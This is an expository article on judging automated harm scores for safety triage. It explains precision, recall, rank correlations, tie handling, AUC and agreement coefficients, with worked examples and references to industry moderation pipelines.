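# Rank correlation as a validity measure for automated harm scores in safety triage

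## What safety triage is and what a harm score must do

Safety triage means sorting material by likely harm so that limited human review goes to the worst cases first. AI companies and outside evaluators do this with chatbot conversations and with transcripts of agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves). A model gives each item a harm score, which is a number or an ordered grade for how harmful the item is. People then read the items with the highest scores.

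Safety teams use triage because there are too many messages for people to review. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Clio*, a paper on how the AI company Anthropic studies the use of its chatbot Claude, that users send millions of messages a day, far more than a human team could meaningfully analyze. They added that reading them is repetitive and can expose reviewers to distressing content.

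Social media companies met the same problem earlier. Facebook at first relied on users to report bad posts. *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020) explains that by 2020 the company had stopped simply reviewing reports in chronological order and was ranking posts by how fast they spread, how severe the harm was and how likely they were to break the rules. Meta, Facebook's parent company, later said it changed its approach because reviewers had been spending too much of their time on mild or plainly harmless posts. In Britain, Ofcom's draft *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), not yet in force, uses nearly the same criteria. It asks large services, and services of any size that are at risk of several kinds of illegal harm, for a prioritisation policy that weighs how many users would encounter the content, how severe the harm is and how likely the content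 is to be illegal. Spread matters less in a private chat with a model, so the harm score needs to capture severity and likelihood.

A company that uses automated harm scores to decide what its reviewers examine needs evidence that the scores track harm as people judge it. One common form of evidence is the rank correlation between the model's scores and human ratings, a coefficient from -1 to 1 that measures how closely the two sets of scores agree on the order of the same items. The coefficient's value as evidence depends on how the company uses the scores.

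### From conversation to action

A triage pipeline starts with a choice of which items to score. An item can be one message, a whole conversation or everything a user did in a month, and harm that is visible at one of these levels may be invisible at another. The choice also determines which traffic is never scored, and a model can't flag harm in that traffic however well it ranks the rest. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons misuse did not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges.

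Next, a model called the scorer gives each item a harm score. Papers also call this model a judge, a monitor or a classifier. Its output takes several forms. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses two scales from 1 to 7, one for how likely a piece of advice is to harm a particular user and one for how severe the harm would be. Each grade on the likelihood scale has a description and an example. A 7 means "virtually certain", and its example is telling someone with no income to take on major debt. The moderation model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment or self-harm.

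The scores then order the items in a queue or sort them into groups, and people review some of them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this stage for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account, and trained staff read it in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the case, give it low priority, escalate it or find a violation that warrants a ban. If a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police.

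The actions taken at the end of the pipeline differ widely in number. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for child abuse reports, in the first half of 2026. The company made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, but it gave no baseline for that figure, as Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Such counts measure a pipeline's activity but not how many serious cases it missed.

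### Hierarchical summarization at Anthropic

One company, Anthropic, has described its pipeline in enough detail to follow from end to end. In October 2024 it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer, which made possible a kind of misuse that is hard to see in any single exchange. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing a page, or may be running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) explains how Anthropic monitors for this misuse.

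A model first summarizes each interaction. The prompt and response together can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), including screenshots, and the summary compresses them to a few hundred. It records what the user wanted and whether anything happened in the real world as a result. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a model's context at once, so the model then summarizes them together, usually all those from one user. This usage summary breaks down what the user was doing, analyzes possible harms and cites representative interactions.

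The team added definitions of harm tiers to the prompt, with examples of behavior for each, to decide which users a human should review. The model assigns a tier along with the summary. The team also instructed it to flag anything overtly harmful that the definitions don't cover. Because of that instruction, the system at least once flagged attempts to buy precursors for explosives, which were not in the written specification. A reviewer reads the usage summary first. If the summary seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others. A confirmed violation can lead to a warning or a ban. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says that by August 2025 the company was also using the technique to look for harmful cyber activity.

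The team checked the two layers separately. Staff compared the interaction summaries with the original exchanges, which came from internal attack exercises and real use, and graded the summaries' accuracy and completeness on a four-point scale from "Yes" to "No". They found 96% of them accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. These results are good, but they cover only the lower layer, and an accurate summary can still be put in the wrong tier. The team checked the tiers by measuring precision and recall against the reviewers' judgment, then adjusted the prompt to improve the results, but it published no figures for this check.

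The team did not use rank correlation in any of this, which was reasonable. The system sorted users into a small set of tiers and did not rank them within a tier, so there was no full ordering to test. The team needed to know whether the right users reached a reviewer.

### Precision and recall

Both measures require a yes-or-no decision from the system and a yes-or-no correct answer to compare it with. A false positive is a harmless item that the system flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it misses. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter account of the tool described in the paper by Tamkin and colleagues, gives examples of each from the company's safety classifiers. The classifiers sometimes flagged job seekers who wanted advice on their résumés and players discussing combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. They sometimes missed violating content when the user had asked for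 a translation.

Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Recall is the share of harmful items that the system flags:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are doing something serious. The system sends 50 users to review, and 15 of them are serious cases. Precision is 15/50, or 30%, and recall is 15/20, or 75%. Lowering the score cutoff for review can raise recall and never reduces it, but it usually reduces precision because the system also sends more harmless users to review.

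A classifier's precision can improve while its recall stays about the same. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new classifier for child sexual abuse material would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. For every 100 images the old tool flags, the new one would flag 52 with about the same number of hits. Reviewers would therefore have about half as many images to check, and each flag would be about 1.9 times (1/0.52) as likely to be right.

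An overall recall figure can also hide large differences between groups. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) examined the classifier's published results by group. The main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported racial groups. They praised the company for publishing these results, and pointed out that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their makers publish nothing comparable.

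Precision is much easier to measure than recall because it can be calculated from the verdicts reviewers already give on flagged items. Recall depends on the harmful items that nobody flagged, so someone has to search the unflagged items too. This is a weak point in Anthropic's check of its harm tiers. In the workflow that Sumers and colleagues describe, reviewers opened the underlying interactions when they agreed that a summary looked bad. If a harmful user's summary looked innocent, reviewers had no reason to open the interactions, and the case would not have counted as a miss. The reviewers had also read the model's verdict before forming their own, which tends to increase agreement between the two.

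### Ordering a queue and triggering action

A harm score can do two jobs, and evidence that it does one of them well may say little about the other.

In a queue, the harm score sets the order in which conversations are reviewed. If a team can read 50 of 10,000 conversations a day, its review capacity is 50, and only the choice of those 50 matters. If an update to the scorer raises every score by ten points on a scale from 0 to 100, reviewers still get the same 50 conversations in the same order.

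With a threshold, the score triggers the action. Suppose the company suspends any account that scores 80 or more. After the same update, every account that used to score between 70 and 79 is suspended, though no account has become more harmful relative to any other. A rank correlation would not change, because the accounts are still in the same order.

The two jobs also differ when serious cases surge. A fixed queue always yields 50 conversations, so some serious cases rank too low to be included and have to wait. A threshold flags every account that scores above it, whether that is 5 or 500, so the backlog grows if a person has to confirm each one.

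Real systems mix the two. King and Gotimer described a Facebook system that could remove a post automatically when a violation was nearly certain, and that ranked less certain cases for people to read. OpenAI's moderation model supports both uses by returning scores and flags together. Harm tiers such as Anthropic's are closer to a threshold, because whether a reviewer sees a user depends on which side of a line between two tiers the user falls. If one tier holds more users than the team can review, the team can't use the tiers to choose among them.

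A system can have different thresholds for different actions, such as banning an account and referring it to the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, the scene of an act of violence, because the company had banned an account in June but had not alerted the police. People make that kind of decision, with a score as at most one input. But the case shows how much the gap between the two thresholds can matter, and ranking accounts does not determine where either threshold should be.

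A review queue does not always put the most harmful items first. Under Ofcom's draft code, when images match the digital fingerprints of known abuse material, services should give priority to the matches most likely to be false positives. Reviewers are checking for the matching system's errors, so a score that ranked the most certain abuse first would put the matches they most need to check last. Under the same part of the code, services should also balance precision and recall, and review that balance at least every six months.

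### Reliability and criterion validity

Whatever a harm score is used for, testing it means comparing it with something, and the literature is imprecise about which things it compares. In measurement theory, reliability is how consistently different raters, or the same rater on different occasions, give the same rating. Criterion validity is how well a score tracks an accepted outside standard. In safety triage, that standard is the reference rating, which is one person's rating of an item or the average of several people's.

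Reliability applies to automated scorers as well as to people. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an evaluation of how chatbots handle mental health crises, had its scorer grade every response three times and reported the spread of the three grades. A small spread means that the scorer grades consistently, though it could be making the same mistake each time.

Comparing people's harm ratings with one another tests how reliable those ratings are as a reference, and researchers can do this before they evaluate any automated scorer. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected 15,000 ratings for 150 prompts, an average of 100 per prompt, and deliberately sought out prompts on which people disagree.

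Comparing a scorer with humans tests the scorer, provided the human judgments are sound. *MHSafeEval* (2026) took 100 counseling dialogues that a model had graded for severity from 1 to 5, counted grades of 2 and above as harmful, and asked two experts for independent yes-or-no verdicts. The model matched the experts' individual and consensus verdicts in 77.9% to 86.8% of cases, with recall between 91.5% and 95.2%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was only 0.327 to 0.387, which the paper rates as "fair" while also calling the alignment strong. These figures all compare the model with the experts, so they don't measure how well the experts agreed with each other. If the experts often disagreed, even an excellent scorer could not have matched both, and their disagreement would partly explain the low kappa. The paper calls this a check on the "reliability" of the scoring,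 but in the terms used here it is a test of criterion validity.

Comparing two automated systems does not test the reference or how well a scorer fits it. Anthropic reported a correlation of 0.71 between Clio and the company's older safety classifiers on which groups of conversations were concerning. The comparison was useful for finding disagreements, which revealed the missed translations. But two models can miss the same harms, and a high correlation would then count those shared errors as agreement.

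*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) had one person check 226 responses without seeing the scorer's labels and reported an accuracy of 0.93. Anthropic's workflow did not include this blinding. The paper, too, uses the term "scoring reliability", but with a single rater it could not measure how often another careful person would have marked the same responses differently. A second rater on even part of the sample would have given an estimate.

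## How rank correlation is computed

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are the usual coefficients for measuring how closely harm scores and reference ratings for the same conversations agree on order. Both depend only on the order of the items, but the same ranking mistake lowers them by different amounts.

Suppose several people rate eight conversations for harm from 1 to 7, and a model scores the same conversations from 0 to 100. The numbers in the table are invented. The human ratings are averaged for each conversation, and rank 1 is the most harmful.

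| Conversation | Human rating | Model score | Human rank | Model rank | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.8 | 95 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6.2 | 50 | 2 | 5 | -3 | 9 |
| C | 5.4 | 70 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4.6 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 3.8 | 80 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| F | 2.6 | 30 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 1.8 | 20 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 1.2 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The model has B and E in each other's places and everything else right.

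### Spearman's rho

The psychologist Charles Spearman described his coefficient in 1904. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Spearman rho metric* defines it as the Pearson correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed on ranks instead of raw scores. To compute it, one subtracts the average rank from each conversation's human rank and model rank, multiplies the two differences, and adds up the products across conversations. One then divides that total by the square root of (sum of squared human differences × sum of squared model differences). In the example, the average rank is 4.5, the products add up to 33, and each set of squared differences adds up to 42. Rho is therefore 33/42, or 0.786.

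When no two items share a rank, there is a shortcut, in which n is the number of items:

rho = 1 - 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² - 1))

The squared differences in the table add up to 18, so rho = 1 - 108/504 = 0.786, as before.

### Kendall's tau

Tau comes from comparing items two at a time. A pair of conversations is concordant if the human ratings and the model scores put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. Without ties,

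tau = (concordant pairs - discordant pairs) / all pairs

Eight conversations make 28 pairs. The model swaps B and E. This moves B below C and D and moves E above them, so the model also reverses the pairs B–C, B–D, C–E and D–E. There are then 5 discordant pairs and 23 concordant ones, so tau = (23 − 5)/28 = 0.643.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Kendall tau metric*, Gustav Fechner and others discussed this measure around 1900, and Maurice Kendall later rediscovered it independently. Kendall's *A new measure of rank correlation* (1938) presented it as easy to calculate and natural to interpret. For two conversations drawn at random, tau is the probability that the pair is concordant minus the probability that it is discordant. Without ties, the two probabilities add up to 1, so the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau)/2. A tau of 0.6 then means that the scorer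 orders 80% of pairs as people do and reverses 20%. The example's 0.643 corresponds to 82% in the same order.

The usual way of describing Kendall's tau in words can mislead. Newson (2002), in *Parameters behind “nonparametric” statistics*, gives the example of two lecturers whose marks for the same exam scripts have a tau of 0.7, and describes them as "70% more likely to agree than to disagree" on which of two scripts is better. The 70% is a difference in percentage points. Without ties, the lecturers agree on 85% of pairs and disagree on 15%, so agreement is almost six times as likely as disagreement.

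Rho is harder to interpret than tau. Encyclopedia of Mathematics explains it using two comparisons among three randomly drawn items. One is between the human ratings of the first and second items, and the other is between the model scores of the first and third. Rho is three times the difference between the probability that the two comparisons point the same way and the probability that they point opposite ways. Few readers of a validation report will find this helpful. Newson prefers tau because it is easier to interpret and its confidence intervals are more reliable, and adds that rho's early advantage was that it was much easier to calculate by hand.

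### Why rho is usually the larger number

Tau counts every reversed pair equally. When there are no ties, rho is the same calculation with each pair weighted by how many ranks apart people placed the two conversations. The five reversed pairs in the example are 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 ranks apart, for a total of 9. The total for all 28 pairs is 84, which leaves 75 for the pairs that aren't reversed. Rho is therefore (75 - 9)/84, again 0.786.

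A reasonable scorer mostly misorders conversations that people found close in harm, and these mistakes lower rho only slightly. If the model had swapped only the neighbors D and E, rho would be 0.976 and tau 0.929. A large mistake can make rho lower than tau. If a scorer orders B to H perfectly but puts A, the worst conversation, at the bottom, rho is 0.333 and tau is 0.5.

*Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (Gan, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) shows the usual pattern. It compares three language-model judges with human experts on the quality of automatically written data reports. Rho was larger than tau in all six comparisons, one for each judge on each of two datasets. For the strictest judge on one dataset, the average tau was 0.55 and the average rho 0.60. Each ranking had only five reports, and results varied a lot between the four annotators, so the exact values mean little. But the abstract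 gives only the tau. A reader who set it beside a rho of 0.60 from another study might conclude that the other judge was better, even though this judge's rho is also 0.60.

When two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution (the two-variable version of the bell curve), tau can be calculated from their ordinary (Pearson) correlation, r. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* gives the formula as tau = (2/π) × arcsin(r). A tau of 0.33 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.5, and a tau of 0.5 to one of 0.71. The lecturers' tau of 0.70 becomes 0.89, which Newson calls more impressive to an audience used to Pearson correlations. Under the same assumption, Spearman's rho stays within about 0.02 of the Pearson correlation, so the formula also gives a rough idea of the gap between rho and tau. Newson expects a similar formula to hold for many continuous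 distributions. Harm grades on a short scale are not continuous, so a team that wants to compare its tau with someone else's rho should recompute one of them from the data.

### Ties

So far every conversation has had its own rank, but real harm scores usually contain ties. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) notes that an average of several people's ratings can fall between whole numbers, while a model judge gives only whole numbers. On a scale from 1 to 7, about one pair in seven ties even if the scores are spread evenly over the grades. In practice the scores are uneven because most traffic is harmless. If 90% of conversations get the lowest grade, at least 81% of all pairs tie.

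When items tie, the standard way to compute rho is to give each one the average of the ranks they occupy. If five conversations share places 4 to 8, each gets rank 6. The shortcut formula is then wrong, but rho is still defined as the Pearson correlation of the ranks, as MathWorld's *Spearman Rank Correlation Coefficient* notes. Statistical software normally computes rho from that definition.

With tau there is a real choice to make. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, so it adds nothing to the numerator. The question is whether it should still count in the denominator, and four coefficients differ only in their answer:

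tau-a = (concordant - discordant) / all pairs

tau-b = (concordant - discordant) / √(pairs untied in the human ratings × pairs untied in the model scores)

gamma = (concordant - discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

Somers' D = (concordant - discordant) / pairs untied in the human ratings

Leo Goodman and William Kruskal proposed gamma in the 1950s, and Robert Somers proposed D in 1962. All four measures equal plain tau when the data have no ties.

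Three scorers applied to the same eight conversations illustrate the effect. The *fine scorer* is the one from the first table. The *rounded scorer* groups those scores into three grades: high for 90 and above (A), medium for 65 to 89 (C and E) and low for the rest. The *error-free scorer* also uses three grades but puts A in high, B and C in medium and the other five in low, so it never reverses a pair from the human order. Each three-grade scorer ties 11 of the 28 pairs. The rounded scorer orders 14 of the other 17 correctly and reverses 3.

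| Coefficient | Fine scorer | Rounded scorer | Error-free scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| tau-a | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| tau-b | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| gamma | 0.64 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Somers' D | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Rounding discards information and lowers every coefficient except gamma, which rises slightly because it leaves out the pairs that the rounded scorer no longer separates. The choice of coefficient also affects which scorer ranks best. The error-free scorer beats the fine one by rho, tau-b and gamma, but loses narrowly by tau-a and Somers' D because it leaves 11 pairs tied, while the fine scorer orders only 5 wrongly.

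Gamma is the riskiest of these measures for triage. A scorer that marks A as harmful and gives the other seven the same low grade has a tau-a of 0.25 but a gamma of 1, even though it ties 21 of the 28 pairs.

Kendall (1945), in *The treatment of ties in ranking problems*, compared two older corrections for ties and set out when each is better. Urbano and Marrero (2017), in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, explain that tau-a measures an observer's accuracy against a true order without ties, so the observer should have separated every pair. Tau-b measures agreement between two observers when there is no true order, so neither loses credit for tied pairs, where agreement can't be determined. Newson notes that people quote tau-b more often, and it is the default in SciPy, a widely used Python library. But a team that validates a scorer treats the human ratings as the standard, which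 is closer to the case for tau-a.

Reviewers have to read tied conversations in some order. If the system picks that order at random, tau-a is the average tau of the resulting queues, which is another reason it suits a review queue. Urbano and Marrero show this with six items, three of which an observer ties. The six ways of breaking the tie give taus from 0.2 to 0.6, and their average equals the tau-a of 0.4. Rho computed with average ranks is higher than the average rho of the randomly ordered queues. For the error-free scorer, the two values are 0.87 and 0.75.

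Tau-a can be low even for a scorer that agrees perfectly with people, because people also give different conversations the same grade. Suppose people give 90 of 100 conversations the lowest grade, 8 a middle grade and 2 the top grade. Only 916 of the 4,950 pairs have different human grades, so a scorer that copied the human grades exactly would have a tau-a of 916/4,950, or about 0.19.

Somers' D corrects for ties in the human ratings. Newson writes it as the tau-a between ratings and scores, divided by the tau-a of the ratings with themselves. The perfect copy of the ratings then gets 0.19/0.19 = 1. A scorer still loses credit for tying two conversations that people rated differently, but how it orders conversations that people rated equal has no effect. This suits triage, because it doesn't matter which of two equally harmless conversations reviewers see first. Urbano and Marrero raise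 the possibility, for future work, of a stricter measure that counts ordering two truly equal items as an error. In triage, it would penalize a scorer for differences that don't affect which conversations should be reviewed first.

D has two versions, and papers should state which one they use. The version here excludes pairs that tie in the human ratings. The reverse version excludes pairs that tie in the model scores, and it would give the error-free scorer 1 instead of 0.61. When both versions are positive, tau-b is their geometric mean (the square root of their product), so √(0.61 × 1) gives the 0.78 in the table.

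If a scorer gives every conversation the lowest grade, its tau-a and D are 0, as they should be, because it doesn't distinguish between any conversations. Its rho, tau-b and gamma are undefined because their denominators are zero. A team that averages one of these three measures over several test sets and drops the undefined values would leave out the sets on which the scorer was useless.

### Yes/no labels and the AUC

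Often the human reference is only a verdict of harmful or harmless. Somers' D then uses only pairs with one harmful and one harmless conversation. It equals the probability that the harmful conversation has the higher score minus the probability that it has the lower score.

Researchers who build classifiers usually report the same information as the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This curve plots recall against the share of harmless items flagged as the cutoff moves. The AUC equals the chance that a random harmful item outscores a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. It follows that

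Somers' D = 2 × AUC - 1

Suppose people call A, B and C harmful and the other five harmless, which makes 15 mixed pairs. For the fine scorer, A outscores all five harmless conversations, C outscores four and B outscores three, so the AUC is 12/15, or 0.8. D is (12 - 3)/15 = 0.6, which is 2 × 0.8 - 1. The rounded scorer ranks 9 pairs correctly, ties 5 and reverses 1. Its AUC is 11.5/15, or 0.77, and its D is 0.53.

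If the scorer also gives only yes or no, Newson shows that D is a difference between two proportions. In triage, this is recall minus the share of harmless items flagged. For example, if 10 of 100 conversations are harmful and a scorer flags 5 of those and nothing else, recall is 50%, D is 0.5 and the AUC is 0.75. Rho and tau-b are both 0.69, and tau-a is 0.09. Gamma is 1 even though the scorer misses half of the harmful conversations.

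Unlike rho, D and the AUC don't depend on the ratio of harmful to harmless items in the sample, because they only compare harmful items with harmless ones.

### Changes of scale

Any strictly increasing change to either set of scores leaves rho and every version of tau unchanged, because it preserves the order of every pair, including ties, and therefore the ranks. Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists this as a property that tau shares with rho but not with the Pearson correlation.

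The Pearson correlation between the raw human ratings and model scores in the first table is 0.84. If the model still scored A at 95 but scored B through H at 5, 7, 6, 8, 3, 2 and 1, the order would not change, so rho would still be 0.786 and tau 0.643. The Pearson correlation would drop to 0.59, because the scores would no longer rise roughly linearly with the ratings.

The coefficients therefore can't detect an offset, which is the average amount by which a scorer's scores lie above or below the reference ratings once both are on the same scale. They also can't detect whether the gaps between scores are too large or too small. A scorer that gave harmless small talk a 90 and instructions for a bomb a 91 could have a rho of 1. This is often an advantage for a queue, because a rank correlation compares two models on order alone, even if one clusters its scores near the top and the other spreads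 them out.

Rounding turns different scores into equal ones, so it is not a strictly increasing change. That is why the rounded scorer did worse than the fine scorer it came from. A team that collects scores from 0 to 100 but stores only a harm tier should compute the coefficient on the tiers if reviewers will see the tiers.

Rho and tau also don't depend on where in the list a mistake happens. Swapping A and B, the two worst conversations, lowers either coefficient as much as swapping G and H, the two mildest. Some other coefficients give more weight to mistakes near the top.

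## Rank correlation or agreement: which one fits which use

An agreement coefficient measures how closely two raters' ratings match, so unlike a rank correlation, it drops when a scorer is consistently too harsh. Whether the drop matters depends on how a company uses the scores.

Suppose people give eight conversations harm ratings of 1 through 8 on a ten-point scale, and a model scores each conversation two points higher. This *shifted scorer* has the order exactly right, so its rho is 1, but every score is too high.

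### The agreement coefficients

Percent agreement is the simplest measure:

percent agreement = items with identical ratings / all items

The exact agreement rate is 0 for the shifted scorer. It treats a miss of one point the same as a miss of nine, and it counts matches that happen by chance in full.

Cohen's kappa corrects for that luck:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

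Chance agreement is how often the two raters would match if each kept their own mix of grades but assigned them at random. In the example, the people and the model have six grades in common, 3 to 8, and each gives every one of those grades to one conversation in eight. Chance agreement is therefore 6 × 1/8 × 1/8, or 0.094. Kappa is (0 - 0.094)/(1 - 0.094), or about -0.10, so by this measure a scorer that orders the conversations perfectly does slightly worse than chance.

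Weighted kappa makes large misses cost more than small ones:

weighted kappa = 1 - (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the two grades. The shifted scorer is always 2 points off, random pairing of the grades would be 3.09 points off on average, and weighted kappa is 0.35. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the squared distance. The average penalty is then 4 for the shifted scorer and 14.5 for random pairing, and weighted kappa is 0.72. Because the same grades can give such different values, a weighted kappa is hard to interpret when a paper doesn't name the weights.

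Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole pool, whoever gave them. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, explains that alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with several kinds of scale. The user chooses how to measure disagreement. With squared distances, the shifted scorer's alpha is 1 - 4/13.3, or 0.70. If any two different grades count as a complete mismatch, alpha is -0.05, compared with a Cohen's kappa of -0.10. James calls this version of alpha equivalent to kappa when there are two raters, but the two are usually close rather than identical because alpha pools both raters' grades to estimate chance.

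The intraclass correlation, or ICC, splits the variation in the ratings into parts. Unell and colleagues point out that alpha does not normally rest on a statistical model of this kind. The absolute-agreement version for a single rater is

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Item variance reflects real differences between conversations, rater variance reflects differences in strictness, and the residual is everything else. In the example these are 6, 2 and 0, which gives an ICC of 6/8, or 0.75. The consistency version of the ICC leaves out rater variance, so it can't detect an offset, just as rho can't, and the shifted scorer gets 6/6, or 1.

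### Two scorers with opposite faults

A second scorer, the *swapping scorer*, gives the same eight conversations 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8 and 7. Its average is right, but it reverses the order within each successive pair.

| Measure | Shifted scorer | Swapping scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Percent agreement | 0% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | -0.10 | -0.14 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.35 | 0.62 |
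| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distance | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Conversations scored 7 or more (people: 2) | 4 | 2 |

If reviewers have time to read three conversations, the shifted scorer sends them the three worst, while the swapping scorer sends them the two worst and the fourth worst. The shifted scorer is therefore better for a queue, but a team that chose by weighted kappa, alpha or the ICC would pick the swapping scorer.

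If the company suspends every account with a score of 7 or more, it will suspend four accounts using the shifted scorer but only two using human scores. The swapping scorer would lead it to suspend the same two accounts as the human scores, so choosing the scorer with the higher rho would be a mistake here. If the shifted scores were instead two points too low, no account would reach 7, and rho would still be 1.

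### Agreement when one class is much larger

Chance agreement becomes large when most items belong to one class. This is why kappa was so much lower than percent agreement in *MHSafeEval*, the evaluation of chatbot counselors. The paper's figures for precision and recall make it possible to work out the counts. For one of the experts they are:

| | Expert: harmful | Expert: harmless |
|---|---|---|
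| Scorer: harmful | 75 | 5 |
| Scorer: harmless | 7 | 4 |

The scorer and the expert agree on 79 of 91 dialogues, or 87%. But the scorer called 88% of the dialogues harmful and the expert 90%, and two raters labeling at random at those rates would agree about 80% of the time. The scorer's agreement with the expert is 6.4 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 20 or so, which gives a kappa of 0.33. A scorer that called every dialogue harmful would have agreed with this expert more often, on 82 dialogues (90%), but its kappa would be 0.

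It would be wrong to dismiss the low kappa as a side effect of the unequal classes. In this case the imbalance mostly inflated the percent agreement. The scorer recognized only four of the nine dialogues that the expert considered harmless. With the same error rates in a sample that was half harmful and half harmless, agreement would fall to 68%, while kappa would be 0.36. (Nine dialogues are too few to fix the error rate with any precision.)

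Imbalance alone can also lower kappa. A scorer that classifies 90% of harmful items and 90% of harmless items correctly has a kappa of 0.80 when half the items are harmful, but 0.43 when 5% are. Researchers call this the kappa paradox, and it matters in triage because serious harm is rare. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and which James lists as a more stable alternative, doesn't help here. It is 0.84 for the counts in the table, but would be 0.89 for a scorer that called everything harmful. Reporting the scorer's accuracy on harmful and harmless items separately is more informative.

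*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that researchers typically use plain accuracy only for balanced data. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, found a median agreement with experts of 0.83 across 13 studies and a median kappa of 0.78 across 10. The two medians come from different sets of studies, so the small difference between them doesn't show that chance agreement rarely matters much. In *MHSafeEval*, agreement for a single expert was 0.87, but kappa was 0.33.

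### When rank correlation is the right test

Guides to these measures, including James's and the annotation researchers', mostly match the coefficient to the type of data: kappa for categories, weighted kappa or alpha for ordered grades, and correlations or the ICC for continuous scores. That rule is sensible, but it can't settle the choice for harm scores, because one company may use a score from 0 to 100 to order a queue while another uses the same score to suspend accounts.

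Rank correlation is most clearly the right choice when a score is used only to order a queue. An agreement coefficient would penalize scores that are all too high or too low by the same amount, even though this offset doesn't change the order.

Rank correlation is also the practical choice when people and the model use different scales, because kappa requires both to use the same grades. If people rate from 1 to 7 and the model scores from 0 to 100, a team could divide the model's scale into seven bands, but kappa would then depend on where the team set the boundaries. Averaged human ratings cause a similar problem, since a reference rating of 4.3 can't match any whole-number grade.

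Raters can also agree on order but differ in strictness. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) describe an example in *DisaBench*, a Microsoft benchmark of harms to people with disabilities. Four annotators reviewed 175 prompts from twelve categories of harm, such as stereotyping and dangerous physical advice. They marked each prompt as mild, moderate or severe for how urgently it needed a response, its legal consequences and the harm to a person. Agreement on these ratings, measured by alpha, was only 0.43 to 0.56. On a separate harmfulness rating from 1 to 5, alpha was 0.63, and the annotators' median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Yet they put the categories in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. For twelve categories, a correlation that high allows only one or two swaps between neighbors.

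This result concerns averages over categories of 10 to 32 prompts each, and disagreements about single prompts largely cancel out in such averages. A triage queue consists of single conversations, and the annotators agreed much less on single items. When pairs of them judged 525 individual model responses as harmful or safe, kappa averaged 0.31 and they disagreed on 27% of the responses. That was a different task with a yes-or-no answer, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but 0.99 is not a realistic expectation for individual items. Kim and colleagues also found that each annotator gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability, which is hard to reconcile with nearly identical rankings.

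Ranks discard differences in how strict raters are, but a team that wants to keep those differences can estimate them. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) analyzed 82,256 human ratings of harm on a five-point scale, using a statistical model with a separate term for each annotator's strictness. Estimating strictness is worth the effort if the company will later have to decide how much harm is too much, because strict and lenient raters disagree about that threshold.

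Finally, rank correlation suits a team that is checking a scorer against a fixed reference. Agreement coefficients treat raters as equals, which makes sense for two annotators when neither is assumed to be correct. A team with a fixed reference wants to know how much of the reference order the scorer recovers, and Somers' D is the best rank measure for this.

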